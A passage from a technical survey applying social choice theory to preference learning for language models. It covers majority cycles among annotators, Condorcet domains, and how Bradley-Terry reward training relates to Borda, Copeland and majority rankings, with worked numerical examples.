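The ceiling applies only to the set of k responses with the fewest orders. Other sets can have many more, so the ceiling does not limit the total number of rankings. Fishburn's domain, for example, is larger than the single-peaked domain, although both have the same lowest count for any fixed k once n is large. The ceiling does not determine coverage either, since single-peaked, balanced and caterpillar domains have identical counts for every k but differ in outer diversity.

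Abundance, like the attribute counts described earlier, does not depend on how many annotators hold each order. To take these numbers into account, Karpov and colleagues replace the number of orders by their entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a total is spread over categories. For a set A of k responses, let p_i be the share of annotators who hold the i-th order of A. The index is the entropy of the least diverse set:

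$$\min_{A}\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

If 1,000 annotators split evenly over four orders of a triple, the entropy is ln 4, or about 1.39. If 997 hold one order and the other three have one annotator each, it is about 0.02. When the entropy is this low, one annotator changing their mind could reduce the number of orders from four to three.

Entropy can differ between domains with equal counts, even if exactly one annotator holds each ranking. In a group-separable domain, every set of k responses splits the rankings into 2^(k−1) equal groups, so the index takes its highest possible value for that many orders, (k−1) ln 2. Single-peaked rankings split less evenly. Of the eight single-peaked rankings of a, b, c and d, four order a, b and c as cba, two as bca, one as abc and one as bac. The entropy for this triple is 1.21, compared with 1.39 for any triple in a group-separable domain.

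Such differences affect how much of a domain's diversity appears in a sample of annotators. On seven responses, only one of the 64 single-peaked rankings puts the first three responses in the order abc. If 50 annotators each pick a single-peaked ranking at random, there is a 45% chance that none picks it. In a group-separable domain, each of a triple's four orders appears in a quarter of the rankings, so 50 annotators will almost certainly include all four. Karpov and colleagues simulated samples of this size, drawing 2,000 from each of several domains. Among the Condorcet domains, the caterpillar domain had the highest average counts on sets of three, four and five responses. On sets of six, the domain with 96 rankings had a higher average.

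## Transitive majorities without a Condorcet domain: when the proportions of annotators suffice

A Condorcet domain guarantees a transitive majority for every profile that annotators could form from its rankings. But a finished dataset contains just one profile for each prompt, and only that profile needs to be free of cycles, which is a much weaker requirement. A profile can meet it even if every possible ranking has supporters, as long as the proportions are right.

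### Opposite rankings cancel

Suppose many annotators rank three responses in these proportions:

| abc | acb | bac | bca | cab | cba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

All six orders occur, so the profile violates all nine never conditions. Yet 55% of annotators prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 65% prefer a to c, so the majority ranking is abc.

The explanation is that opposite rankings cancel. An annotator with the ranking abc and one with cba disagree about every pair. Removing both leaves every *margin* unchanged, where the margin of a over b is the share of annotators who prefer a to b minus the share who prefer b to a. Cancelling as many opposites as possible leaves three rankings:

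| Opposite rankings | Shares | Left after cancelling |
|---|---|---|
| abc and cba | 30% and 15% | 15% abc |
| acb and bca | 15% and 10% | 5% acb |
| bac and cab | 20% and 10% | 10% bac |

None of the three rankings puts *a* last, so they satisfy a never condition and cannot produce a cycle. Their margins are 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, the same as in the full profile.

*Partial single-peakedness* (Feld and Grofman, 1986) used cancellation to explain a simulation that Niemi published in 1969. Niemi found that transitive majorities became more likely as the share of single-peaked rankings rose, even when that share was well below 100%, and that they were more common in larger groups. The other rankings in the simulation were random, so in a large group they mostly cancelled out.

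### The exact condition for three responses

Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Choosing subsets*, give a condition that is both necessary and sufficient for a transitive majority. Let x be the number of annotators with the ranking abc minus the number with cba. Let y be the same difference for bca and acb, and z for cab and bac. These three numbers determine every margin, counted in votes:

$$\begin{aligned}
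\text{a over b:}&\quad x - y + z\\
\text{b over c:}&\quad x + y - z\\
\text{c over a:}&\quad -x + y + z
\end{aligned}$$

The cycle a over b, b over c, c over a requires all three margins to be positive. Adding the margins in pairs gives 2x, 2y and 2z, so x, y and z must be positive too. The rankings left after cancelling are then abc, bca and cab, the same three as in the smallest example of a cycle. Each must also have fewer supporters left than the other two combined, so this cycle occurs exactly when x, y and z could be the side lengths of a triangle. The reverse cycle requires the same of cba, acb and bac.

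If no pair is tied, a profile can therefore avoid a cycle in two ways. The rankings left after cancelling may satisfy a never condition, which Regenwetter and Grofman call *net value restriction*. Or one of those rankings may have more annotators than the others combined, which makes it the majority ranking. This is called a *net preference majority*. For example, if 40 annotators with abc, 20 with bca and 15 with cab are left, the majority ranking is abc, but if the numbers are 40, 25 and 20, there is a cycle.

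Ties need separate treatment, which Feld and Grofman's earlier version of the condition did not give them. If two annotators rank the options abc, one ranks them bca and one ranks them cab, then a beats b and b beats c, but a and c tie. The majority ranking is then not transitive, even though it contains no cycle.

With more than three responses, the condition has to hold for every triple, and different annotators may cancel on different triples. For instance, the rankings abcd and cbad cancel on a, b and c, where they are opposites, but not on any triple containing d, which both put last.

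Regenwetter and Grofman applied net value restriction to a three-candidate election at the Mathematical Association of America. Voters only marked the candidates they approved of, so the researchers used a statistical model to estimate the rankings behind the votes. Every candidate came first, second and last for at least 14% of voters, so every never condition failed. But net value restriction held for every mix of rankings that fitted the votes. *General concepts of value restriction and preference majority* (Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman, 2003) also reports transitive majorities in four US election surveys that violate Sen's condition.

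Anyone with complete pairwise counts can look for cycles directly. The condition is useful because it explains which mixtures of opinion produce them. Spanjaard and Weng study the related question of when a table of margins could have come from single-peaked rankings, and they give an algorithm that recognises such tables in polynomial time. The margins in the first example could have come from single-peaked rankings, because a profile with 15% abc, 5% acb, 45% bac and 35% cab has the same margins, and all its rankings are single-peaked on the line bac.

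This arithmetic also covers annotators who report ties or contradict themselves. Regenwetter, Marley and Grofman (2002), in *A general concept of majority rule*, convert any set of pairwise judgements on three responses into rankings with the same margins. Someone who puts a first and cannot separate b from c counts as half an abc and half an acb. Someone who prefers a to b, b to c and c to a counts as one abc, one bca and one cab, so a single inconsistent annotator pushes the majority towards a cycle as strongly as three consistent annotators whose rankings form one.

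A rougher test uses only the sizes of the majorities. A consistent annotator can agree with at most two of the three preferences in a cycle of three, so the three majorities add up to at most 200%, and the smallest is at most two thirds. If every majority is larger than two thirds, there can be no cycle of three, and therefore no cycle of any length.

### Annotators spread evenly around a centre

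Annotators who score responses by weighted sums of three or more features can hold every possible ranking, as shown earlier. Their majority relation is still transitive if their weights are spread symmetrically around a centre. Such symmetry is a special case of a condition from *Intermediate Preferences and the Majority Rule* (Grandmont, 1978). As *Majority relation and median representative ordering* (Demange, 2011) describes it, the condition requires a "total" median, a point such that every flat cut through it leaves half the population on each side. The majority ranking is then the one an annotator at that point would have.

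The symmetric case has a short proof. Let w be the central weights, and suppose that for every annotator with weights w + d there is another with weights w − d. Suppose also that, under the central weights, one response scores higher than another by g. The two annotators' score differences are then g + h and g − h, where h depends on d and on the responses. These add up to 2g, which is positive, so at least one of the two annotators prefers the first response. No majority can therefore oppose the central ranking. If the number of annotators is odd, one of them has the central weights and breaks any tie in favour of that ranking.

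For example, take the earlier responses a, b and c that each have one unit of a different feature, so that an annotator's weights are also their scores:

| Position | Weights | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | (5, 4, 3) | abc |
| First pair | (2, 5, 4) | bca |
| First pair | (8, 3, 2) | abc |
| Second pair | (5, 2, 6) | cab |
| Second pair | (5, 6, 0) | bac |

The profile contains abc, bca and cab, which could produce a majority cycle. But a beats b by three votes to two, b beats c by four to one, and a beats c by three to two, so the majority ranking is the central one, abc.

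Demange objects that such conditions on the distribution of preferences are so strong that they will most likely fail, and that a change in one person's preferences typically leads to cycles. This happens in the example. If the central annotator raises the weight on the third feature from 3 to 6, their ranking becomes cab, and the majorities form a cycle, each by three votes to two. Two camps of unequal size, such as 70% who value brevity and 30% who value detail, would also break the symmetry. The objection matters less when many annotators compare only a few responses, because small departures from symmetry cannot overturn large margins.

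Caplin and Nalebuff (1991), in *Aggregation and Social Choice*, replace exact symmetry with weaker conditions, under which no alternative can win 64% of the vote against the average voter's favourite. This bound does not rule out majority cycles, because an alternative could still win 60% against that favourite.

### How many exceptions a majority can absorb

Suppose most annotators hold rankings from a Condorcet domain, but the remaining share e may hold any rankings. These exceptions change the margin on a pair by at most e, even if they all vote the same way. If the other annotators produce a margin above e on every pair, measured as a share of all annotators, the exceptions do not change the majority relation.

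If a share p of these other annotators is on the majority side of a pair, their margin is (2p − 1)(1 − e). It exceeds e when

$$p > \frac{1}{2(1-e)}$$

| Annotators with arbitrary rankings | Majority needed among the rest, on every pair |
|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% |
| 10% | 55.6% |
| 20% | 62.5% |
| One third | 75% |

The pair with the narrowest majority determines how many exceptions are safe. If the annotators in the domain split 52% to 48% on that pair, the guarantee holds as long as exceptions make up at most 3.8% of all annotators.

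Without a margin, one annotator can create a cycle, as an example from Feld and Grofman shows. Suppose 500 annotators have the ranking abc and 500 have bca. They split evenly on a against b and on a against c. Adding one annotator with the ranking cab breaks both ties and creates a cycle.

The bound assumes the worst case for the exceptions' rankings. If those rankings are random, they mostly cancel, and Feld and Grofman point out that a small coherent group can then decide the majority ranking. With 10,000 random rankings, the margin on each pair has a standard deviation of 100 votes. If 300 more annotators all have the ranking abc, the random votes overturn them on a given pair only if the opposing margin exceeds 300, which has a probability of about 0.1%. Fewer than 3% of the annotators would therefore almost certainly determine the majority ranking, and it would be transitive.

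### How likely cycles are when rankings are random

The standard benchmark in voting theory is the *impartial culture*, in which each person independently picks a ranking at random, with all rankings equally likely. Three annotators can rank three responses in 216 ways, of which 12 (5.6%) produce a cycle. The probability of a cycle rises with the number of annotators, reaching 8.8% for very large groups (Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman, 2003, *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*).

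We can derive that limit. If the majorities on the three pairs were independent coin tosses, two of the eight outcomes would be cycles, a probability of 25%. But annotators who put a over b and b over c also put a over c, so there is a correlation of −1/3 between any two links of a cycle. For a large group the margins are approximately normally distributed, and the probability of a cycle is

$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{3} \approx 0.088$$

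If we instead draw the shares of the six rankings at random, as Liu and colleagues did in their simulation, the limit is exactly 1/16.

More responses give more opportunities for a cycle. Under the impartial culture, the orders of triples that share no responses are independent, and nine responses can be split into three such triples. With many annotators, each triple avoids a cycle with probability 0.912, so all three do with probability 0.912³, or 76%. The probability of a cycle somewhere among the nine responses is therefore at least 24%. For 99 responses, the same calculation gives at least 95%.

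As mentioned earlier, a cycle becomes nearly certain as the number of responses n grows. The bound that Liu and colleagues prove for any number of annotators from three upwards is

$$P(\text{cycle}) \ge 1 - c_1 e^{-c_2 n}$$

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. They extend the result to the *Luce model*, in which each response has a positive weight. An annotator picks a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then picks a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. If all weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, a cycle again becomes nearly certain as n grows, but the constants now depend on the bounds and on the number of annotators.

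A Condorcet winner also becomes unlikely, though more slowly. The probability that one exists falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, and almost as 1/n with a large fixed number of annotators. Liu and colleagues use this result to argue for Nash learning, a method that doesn't use scores.

### More responses or more annotators

In these theorems the number of responses grows while the number of annotators stays fixed. They do not imply that hiring more annotators makes cycles more likely. Under the Luce model with unequal weights, it does the opposite. The probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

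$$\frac{\lambda_a}{\lambda_a + \lambda_b}$$

where λ denotes a weight. This is above one half exactly when a has the larger weight. By the law of large numbers, if the number of responses is fixed and no two weights are equal, the majority ranking of a growing group almost certainly becomes the order of the weights.

Suppose a, b and c have weights 3, 2 and 1. With three annotators, the probability of a cycle is 1/30, or 3.3%. With 101 annotators, it is below 0.1%, although the probability that the majority ranking is not abc is still about 2%. With 1,001 annotators, both probabilities are negligible.

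The formula for a pair is the Bradley–Terry model, with each alternative's score equal to the logarithm of its weight. A reward model with these scores would represent the population's pairwise preferences perfectly, even if the majority preferences of the sampled annotators formed a cycle. Liu and colleagues conclude from their theorem that, with high probability, a reward model cannot accurately capture human preferences. That conclusion holds for the majority preferences of the sampled annotators. If the annotators are a sample from a larger population that follows the Luce model with unequal weights, the cycle is sampling error, and sampling more annotators would remove it.

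The number of annotators needed depends on the number of responses. If n responses have weights evenly spaced over a fixed range, neighbouring weights differ by an amount proportional to 1/n. The number of annotators needed to detect a preference that small grows at least as fast as n², so ten times as many responses would require about a hundred times as many annotators to keep cycles among neighbours equally unlikely.

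### How far equal likelihood describes people

Tsetlin and colleagues prove that, among populations whose own majority relation is transitive, the impartial culture has the highest probability of producing a cycle when there are three options and the sample is very large. They conjecture the same for more options. But if the population's majority relation is a cycle, a large sample will almost certainly reproduce it.

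The theorem does not cover small samples. Suppose slightly more than half of a population holds the ranking abc, and the rest is evenly divided between bca and cab. The population's majority ranking is abc. But in a sample with an odd number of people, a cycle appears whenever none of the three rankings has a majority, and the probability of this can be close to one half. This probability approaches zero only when the sample is large enough that abc almost always has a majority in it.

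Endriss (2015), in *Diversity of Preferences*, puts the share of cyclic profiles at about 25% for five options and many voters in a standard model, but says that cycles play almost no role in real profiles. National election surveys also look very different from the impartial culture. Regenwetter, Adams and Grofman (2002), in *On the (Sample) Condorcet Efficiency of Majority Rule*, drew 10,000 random samples of each size from surveys about three candidates or parties in the United States, Germany and France. Cycles were rare, but the majority ranking in a sample often differed from the one in the full survey:

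| Survey | People per sample | Samples with the survey's majority ranking |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 1996 | 5 | 29% |
| United States, 1996 | 101 | 92% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 3 | 11% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 500 | 65% |
| West Germany, 1976 | 2,000 | 81% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 3 | 77% |
| French Communists, 1988 | 9 | 95% |

A few Communists were enough because they largely agreed with each other, whereas the German respondents were closely divided and only 8% of them held the survey's majority ranking. In preference data with four or ten annotators per prompt, a transitive majority is therefore weak evidence that the wider population has the same majority ranking.

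The agreement rate of 72.6% among InstructGPT's contractors is also well above the 50% expected from random rankings. If every pair were equally lopsided, about 84% of contractors would have taken the majority side on each, more than the two thirds above which cycles are impossible. But the average may include both pairs on which nearly everyone agrees and pairs on which opinion is evenly split. Random rankings are most plausible for responses that people can hardly tell apart, such as several good answers sampled from the same model, and a cycle could form among those even if everyone ranks them above the bad ones.

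## What a reward model learns when the majority is transitive

When the majority relation is transitive, some set of scores orders every pair of responses the way the majority does. Training may not find those scores, because the Bradley–Terry loss depends on the size of each majority as well as its direction. So a reward model can contradict the majority ranking even when all the annotators' rankings come from a Condorcet domain.

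### Training matches vote totals

Assume that annotators compare every pair equally often and that the model can give each response any score. Let P(x ≻ y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. At the minimum of the loss, a tiny change to the score of one response x makes no difference to the loss, which requires

$$\sum_{y \neq x} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x)-r(y))}} = \sum_{y \neq x} P(x \succ y)$$

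The left side is the expected number of rivals that x beats under the model when compared once with each. The right side is the Borda score of x divided by the number of annotators. Training therefore reproduces each response's Borda score, even where it cannot reproduce the votes on individual pairs.

The scores therefore put the responses in Borda order. If r(x) is greater than r(y), the model gives x a higher probability than y of beating each other response, and a probability above one half of beating y. The left side is then larger for x than for y, so the right side is too.

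Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved this in *Distributional Preference Learning* for preference data from people who disagree. The equation is much older, and Halpern and colleagues trace it to a 1929 paper by Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the theory by training a model on comparisons between numbers from 0 to 1. A number below 0.8 was worth its own value to everyone, and a higher one was worth either double its value or nothing, with equal probability. The average value rises steadily with the number, but the share of comparisons won drops at 0.8 from about 0.9 to about 0.45. The learned scores closely followed the share of comparisons won.

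### Five annotators and two rankings

Suppose three annotators hold the ranking abc and two hold bca. Nobody puts b last, so the rankings are single-peaked on the line abc, and the majority ranking is abc. The vote totals are 6 for a, 7 for b and 2 for c, so the reward model puts b first. Setting the score of c to 0, the fitted scores are 1.24 for a and 1.55 for b:

| Pair | Votes | Share of annotators | Model's prediction |
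|---|---|---|---|
| a over b | 3 to 2 | 60% | 42% |
| b over c | 5 to 0 | 100% | 82% |
| a over c | 3 to 2 | 60% | 78% |

The model learns to score b far above c because the annotators unanimously prefer b, but it scores a closer to c because only a narrow majority prefers a to c. It can fit both margins only by scoring b above a, even though the annotators prefer a to b by three votes to two.

The scores of a and b differ only slightly, but the next stage of training can turn this into a large difference in probability. In theory, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(score / penalty weight). If the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, the language model produces b about 95% of the time, although three of the five annotators rank a first.

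To see when this happens in general, we can split the difference between two vote totals into the direct vote and the votes against third responses. Writing N(x, y) for the number of annotators who prefer x to y, the difference between the totals of x and y is

$$N(x,y) - N(y,x) + \sum_{z \neq x,y} \big(N(x,z) - N(y,z)\big)$$

For a and b this is 1 + (3 − 5) = −1. The reward model ranks a pair the same way as the majority whenever the response the majority prefers also does at least as well as its rival against each of the other responses. This condition always holds if the Bradley–Terry model describes the annotators exactly.

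Never conditions do not prevent the conflict. Any three rankings of three responses include two of the clockwise orders abc, bca and cab or two of the anticlockwise orders acb, cba and bac. The responses can be relabelled so that these two rankings are abc and bca, and the example recurs when three annotators hold one and two hold the other. So with three responses, a domain can guarantee that training returns the majority ranking only if it contains at most two rankings, while a Condorcet domain can contain four.

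More responses allow training to overrule larger majorities. Suppose a share p of annotators rank a first, b second and the other responses after them, while the rest rank b first, then the others in the same order, and a last. All these rankings are still single-peaked on one line. With n responses, b has the higher Borda score whenever

$$p < 1 - \frac{1}{n}$$

The threshold is 67% for three responses, 75% for four, and 89% for nine, the most that InstructGPT's contractors ranked at once. If at least this share of annotators rank a response first, no other response can have a higher Borda score, so no larger group can lose in this way.

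The extra responses don't have to contain new ideas. If 70% of annotators hold abc and 30% hold bca, the model puts a first. Adding a paraphrase of c that everyone ranks just below c raises the share of abc annotators that a needs to 75%, so b takes the lead. Halpern and colleagues consider such near-copies a natural risk with language models, which often produce one answer in many wordings. They describe a remedy by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang that gives a response less weight in the loss when many others are similar to it. This keeps the learned scores stable when someone adds a near-copy, but someone must first choose how to measure the distance between responses.

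Training can distort a majority ranking, but the reward model never puts the last response above the first. A Condorcet winner gets more than half the votes in every comparison, so its Borda score is above average. A response that loses to every other by majority gets less than half the votes each time, so its score is below average. With three responses and the majority ranking abc, the model can swap a with b or b with c, but it cannot put c above a.

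### The case for each winner

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses the same five-voter profile, with colours in place of responses, to argue against Borda scoring. It argues that a language model should respect the preference of the majority, who like a best. It also objects to the influence of c. If the five annotators compared only a and b, Borda scoring would put a first. Adding c puts b first, although no annotator changes their mind about a and b, and all of them prefer b to c. Under majority rule, a third response never affects the order of two others.

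In b's favour, every annotator ranks it first or second, while two of the five rank a last. Unlike majority rule, Borda scoring takes this into account. Halpern and colleagues describe the result as a preference for broad acceptability over narrow majority support. They also report the standard criticism that it favours bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. A company that wants one default answer for everybody may see that as an advantage, but someone using the model for creative work may not.

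Borda scoring still measures strength of support only through rankings. An annotator who puts a above b and b above c gives a two votes and b one, whether they adore a or barely prefer it. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which this gives the wrong result if the aim is to maximise the average value to annotators:

| Share of annotators | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Ranking |
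|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 10 | 3 | 2 | abc |
| 30% | 0 | 3 | 2 | bca |
| 10% | 0 | 1 | 2 | cba |
| Average | 6 | 2.8 | 2 | |

The majority ranking is abc, which is also the order of the averages, but the model ranks b first. However, the example would support Borda if the 60% valued a at 4 instead of 10. All rankings would stay the same, but the average for a would fall to 2.4, below the 2.8 for b. Because the comparisons are identical in both cases, no method that uses only comparisons can get both right. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove a general version of this, which applies even with two responses and unlimited data.

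They also show that training does recover the order of the averages if annotators' deviations from the average are independent across responses, follow the same distribution for each response, and can be small. Majority rule gives the same order under these conditions, so they do not favour either method. The example does not meet them, because opinions about a vary widely while everyone values c at 2.

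### One label per pair

Xiao and colleagues ask why reinforcement learning from human feedback works well in practice if it follows the Borda score and can miss a Condorcet winner. They answer that developers usually pay for only one label per pair. They prove that when exactly one annotator compares each pair of responses to a prompt, the fitted scores reproduce the labels' ranking if the labels contain no cycle. They also prove that, in this setting, a response that wins all its comparisons gets the highest score.

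The Borda equivalence explains why. With one label per pair, the Borda score of a response is its number of wins. If the labels form a ranking of n responses, the first has n − 1 wins, the second n − 2, and so on down to zero, so sorting by wins returns the ranking. The loss has no minimum in this case, because it keeps falling as the gaps between the learned scores grow. A small penalty on large scores gives it a minimum, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the learned scores still follow the Borda order.

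The theorem is about agreement with the labels, and the labels may not agree with the majority of annotators. In the five-annotator example, suppose that a developer gives each pair to one annotator, drawn at random and separately for each pair. The label on b and c is certain, and each of the other two favours a with a probability of 60%:

| Labels | Probability | Order of fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
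| a over b, b over c, a over c | 36% | abc |
| a over b, b over c, c over a | 24% | all equal |
| b over a, b over c, a over c | 24% | bac |
| b over a, b over c, c over a | 16% | bca |

The labels match the majority ranking only 36% of the time, and they rank b first slightly more often than a. In 24% of cases the labels form a cycle, although the annotators' majority relation has none. In those cases the model gives b and c equal scores, even though all five annotators prefer b to c. If one randomly chosen annotator labelled all three pairs, the labels would never form a cycle and would match the majority ranking 60% of the time.

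A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose a dataset contains a thousand prompts that pose essentially the same choice between a, b and c, each with one label per pair from a randomly chosen annotator. About 600 labels favour a over b, all thousand favour b over c, and about 600 favour a over c. A network that treats the prompts alike has to fit these shares with one set of scores, so it puts b first, as it would if all five annotators had labelled every pair. One label per pair therefore avoids Borda scoring only if the network can fit each prompt separately, by memorising labels that depend on which annotator happened to be chosen. Xiao and colleagues' theorem is correct for a single prompt, but it is a weak explanation for the success of models that generalise across prompts.

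### Majority verdicts as labels

When several annotators compare the same pair, a developer can replace their votes with a single label naming the majority winner. Xiao and colleagues prove that a reward model trained on these labels ranks responses by how many rivals each one beats by majority, which is the *Copeland rule*. If the majority relation is transitive, this order is the majority ranking. In the five-annotator example, a beats two rivals, b beats one and c beats none, so the model returns abc.

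According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent projects already take majority votes before training to remove noise. Xiao and colleagues recommend doing so for any dataset with several annotators per pair. They call the agreement between ordinary training and majority rule "largely incidental", because it depends on each pair having only one label.

The method needs many annotators when opinion is closely divided. Suppose 60% of a large population hold abc and 40% hold bca, and a developer takes the majority verdict of a random sample on each pair. The result depends on whether the same people judge all three pairs:

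| Annotators per pair | Separate samples: labels match abc | Separate samples: labels form a cycle | Same sample for all pairs: labels match abc |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 24% | 60% |
| 3 | 42% | 23% | 65% |
| 11 | 57% | 19% | 75% |
| 101 | 96% | 2% | 98% |

Asking the same annotators about every pair takes no more labels than drawing new annotators for each pair, and in this population it rules out cycles, because the rankings abc and bca form a Condorcet domain. With separate samples, the domain does not rule out cycles, since the labels on different pairs come from different people.

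Majority verdicts also discard the size of each majority. A three-to-two vote and a five-to-zero vote produce the same label, so the model learns to predict near-certain agreement on a over b even when 40% of annotators disagree. Its scores then show which option the majority prefers but not how contested the choice is. A developer who wants both could keep the original votes and fit a separate model to them.

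### When the score has to follow from features

So far the model could give each response any score. In linear social choice, the model and the annotators must all score responses with weighted sums of the same features, so changing one of the model's scores changes others too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* shows that Bradley–Terry training can then violate two properties, as can training with any other convex loss that meets mild conditions. *Unanimity* requires the model to score x above y if every annotator prefers x. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires it to return the majority ranking whenever the majority relation is transitive and some weighted sum can produce that ranking.

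The failure of unanimity is the more surprising of the two, because training with unrestricted scores always satisfies unanimity when annotators give complete rankings. If every annotator prefers x to y, then in each ranking x beats y and every response that y beats, so x has the higher Borda score.

A small example shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. It uses the same device as the proofs by Hollender and Kraiczy, a pair of similar responses on which everyone agrees. Two annotators judge four responses only by helpfulness, and a third judges only by harmlessness:

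| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Learned score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 0.48 |
| b | 1 | 1 | 0.00 |
| c | 0.1 | 5.5 | −0.40 |
| d | 0 | 5 | −0.37 |

The first two annotators rank the responses abcd and the third ranks them cdba, so the majority ranking is abcd. All three prefer c to d, and c is better than d on both features. Bradley–Terry training on all their comparisons gives helpfulness a weight of 0.079 and harmlessness a weight of −0.075. The learned reward therefore penalizes harmlessness, which none of the annotators does, and ranks c last.

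A model that used helpfulness alone would rank the responses abcd. But it would make the gap between a and b more than five times as large as the gap between b and c, and more even gaps would fit the votes better because both majorities are two to one. Since b is much less harmless than c and d, a negative weight on harmlessness raises b relative to both and evens out the gaps. The weight also puts c below d, but those two responses have such similar features that the error adds little to the loss.

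Larger weights would not solve the problem, because the annotators disagree about the other five pairs, and large reward gaps on those pairs increase the training loss. Hollender and Kraiczy compare this effect to a limited budget, whose allocation depends most on comparisons between very different responses and comparisons in a direction that many other pairs share. In the example, each of the five disputed pairs sets more helpfulness against less harmlessness, and only the comparison of c with d differs. An explicit cap on the size of the weights can cause the same error even with a single annotator.

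Taking majority verdicts first turns the example's labels into the ranking abcd, and training can fit all of them by relying on helpfulness. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* proves that this approach works whenever a weighted sum can produce the majority ranking. When none can, the model has to reverse at least one majority, and the labels do not distinguish a 51% majority from a unanimous one. Every method that uses only the direction of majorities and outputs a weighted sum therefore violates unanimity on some data.

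The paper proposes a different procedure that satisfies both properties. It fills the ranking from the top. For each place, it considers the responses that some weighted sum can put there without contradicting a unanimous preference, and picks the one with the most majority wins. It solves a series of small linear programs for a fixed set of responses, so it would replace the usual loss instead of modifying it.

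### More flexible models and better data

Hollender and Kraiczy show that making the model more flexible is not enough on its own to prevent these errors. Their annotators still use weighted sums of two features, but the model can calculate scores with a polynomial of any fixed degree. Both unanimity and majority consistency can still fail with only three annotators. For degree d, the construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 responses, which is four for a weighted sum and 112 for degree ten. The responses are placed so that the polynomial has no freedom left to correct the order of the one pair on which everyone agrees.

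For unanimity, they prove a similar result for neural networks with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units, provided the weights stay within a certain bound. They conjecture that the result extends to deeper networks and transformers, the architecture behind current language models, as long as the model's size is fixed.

A more flexible model can still help. For any set of responses with different features, a polynomial of high enough degree can give each response any score, which restores the Borda order and therefore unanimity. But the theorems show that a model of any fixed size violates unanimity on some dataset. They also assume fixed features, whereas developers often train the features together with the rest of the reward model.

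How much a failure of unanimity matters depends on who is voting. Hollender and Kraiczy point out that a large group of annotators will rarely be unanimous. They consider the result more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as being helpful and being harmless, and each principle favours one response in every pair. A reward model could then score one answer above another that is both more helpful and less harmful, as in the example.

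Changing the data can help where a larger model does not. Hollender and Kraiczy return to weighted sums and represent each comparison by the difference between the features of its two responses. They assume these differences all have the same length and point in all directions equally often. Bradley–Terry training then satisfies unanimity, even for pairs nobody has compared, if at least two annotators weigh the features differently.

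This is because each annotator's loss then depends only on the size of the learned weights and their angle to the annotator's own weights. If the model reversed a unanimous preference, we could rotate its weights towards that preference without changing their size. This would reduce their angle to every annotator's weights and lower the total loss, so the model cannot have been at the minimum.

Both assumptions about the data matter. If the differences vary in length, unanimity can fail even when all directions are equally common. A developer can make the lengths equal by rescaling the differences in the loss, but covering all directions may require new comparisons. In the four-response example, the developer would add pairs in which one response is both more helpful and more harmless, so that helpfulness and harmlessness no longer always conflict in the data.

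Even with such ideal data, training can violate pairwise majority consistency. Suppose 51% of annotators share one set of weights and 49% share another. To agree with the majority on every possible pair, the model must adopt the larger group's weights exactly, and switch to the other group's if two in a hundred annotators change sides. Minimising the loss produces a compromise that shifts gradually with the size of the groups. Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that majority consistency is desirable in this setting, since many developers would prefer the compromise.

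## What a cycle costs, and ways to train without a single majority ranking

When majority preferences form a cycle, no set of scores can reproduce them all, but training still produces scores. For example, two thirds of annotators might prefer a to b, two thirds b to c, and two thirds c to a. The harm depends largely on which of these comparisons a developer collects.

### The price of one cycle

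If the dataset contains all three pairs equally often, the Bradley–Terry fit gives equal scores, as in the smallest example of a cycle, and predicts even splits. The true split is two to one, so the average loss per comparison is higher than that of a perfect predictor by

$$\frac{2}{3}\ln\frac{2/3}{1/2} + \frac{1}{3}\ln\frac{1/3}{1/2} \approx 0.057$$

This *excess loss*, measured in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), is small compared with the 0.637 nats that even a perfect predictor would incur. Equal scores are a fair summary of a symmetric cycle.

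The result is much worse if one pair is missing. The two remaining majorities fit together without conflict, so the model reproduces both exactly and extrapolates to the third pair by multiplying the odds:

| Missing pair | Ranking by score | Prediction for the missing pair | True share |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and c | abc | 80% prefer a to c | 33% |
| a and b | bca | 80% prefer b to a | 33% |
| b and c | cab | 80% prefer c to b | 33% |

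The excess loss on the collected data is zero, so checking the fit there doesn't reveal the problem. On the missing pair it is 0.51 nats, nine times the excess loss from the full cycle. If the three responses start out equally likely and the penalty weight is 0.1, as in the earlier example, the language model produces the top response 99.9% of the time. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same kind of example to show how strongly reward learning depends on the choice of pairs. Even if the dataset includes the pair a and c, but half as often as each of the other two pairs, the language model produces a about 82% of the time.

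Even with balanced data, chance can decide which option a model favours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues sampled 2,048 comparisons of three colours from a population with a symmetric cycle and used them to train Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. The model trained on a reward named the same colour every time. They attribute this to randomness in training, which gives one colour a slightly higher score that the next stage amplifies.

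### Misfit without a cycle

To see whether scores can fit three pairs exactly, we can add up the log-odds around the circle. This gives the *cycle sum*:

$$\ln\frac{P(a \succ b)}{P(b \succ a)} + \ln\frac{P(b \succ c)}{P(c \succ b)} + \ln\frac{P(c \succ a)}{P(a \succ c)}$$

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of preferring one option to another is the difference between their scores, so the log-odds around any cycle sum to zero. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states that a Bradley–Terry reward fits the log-odds exactly if and only if every cycle sum is zero.

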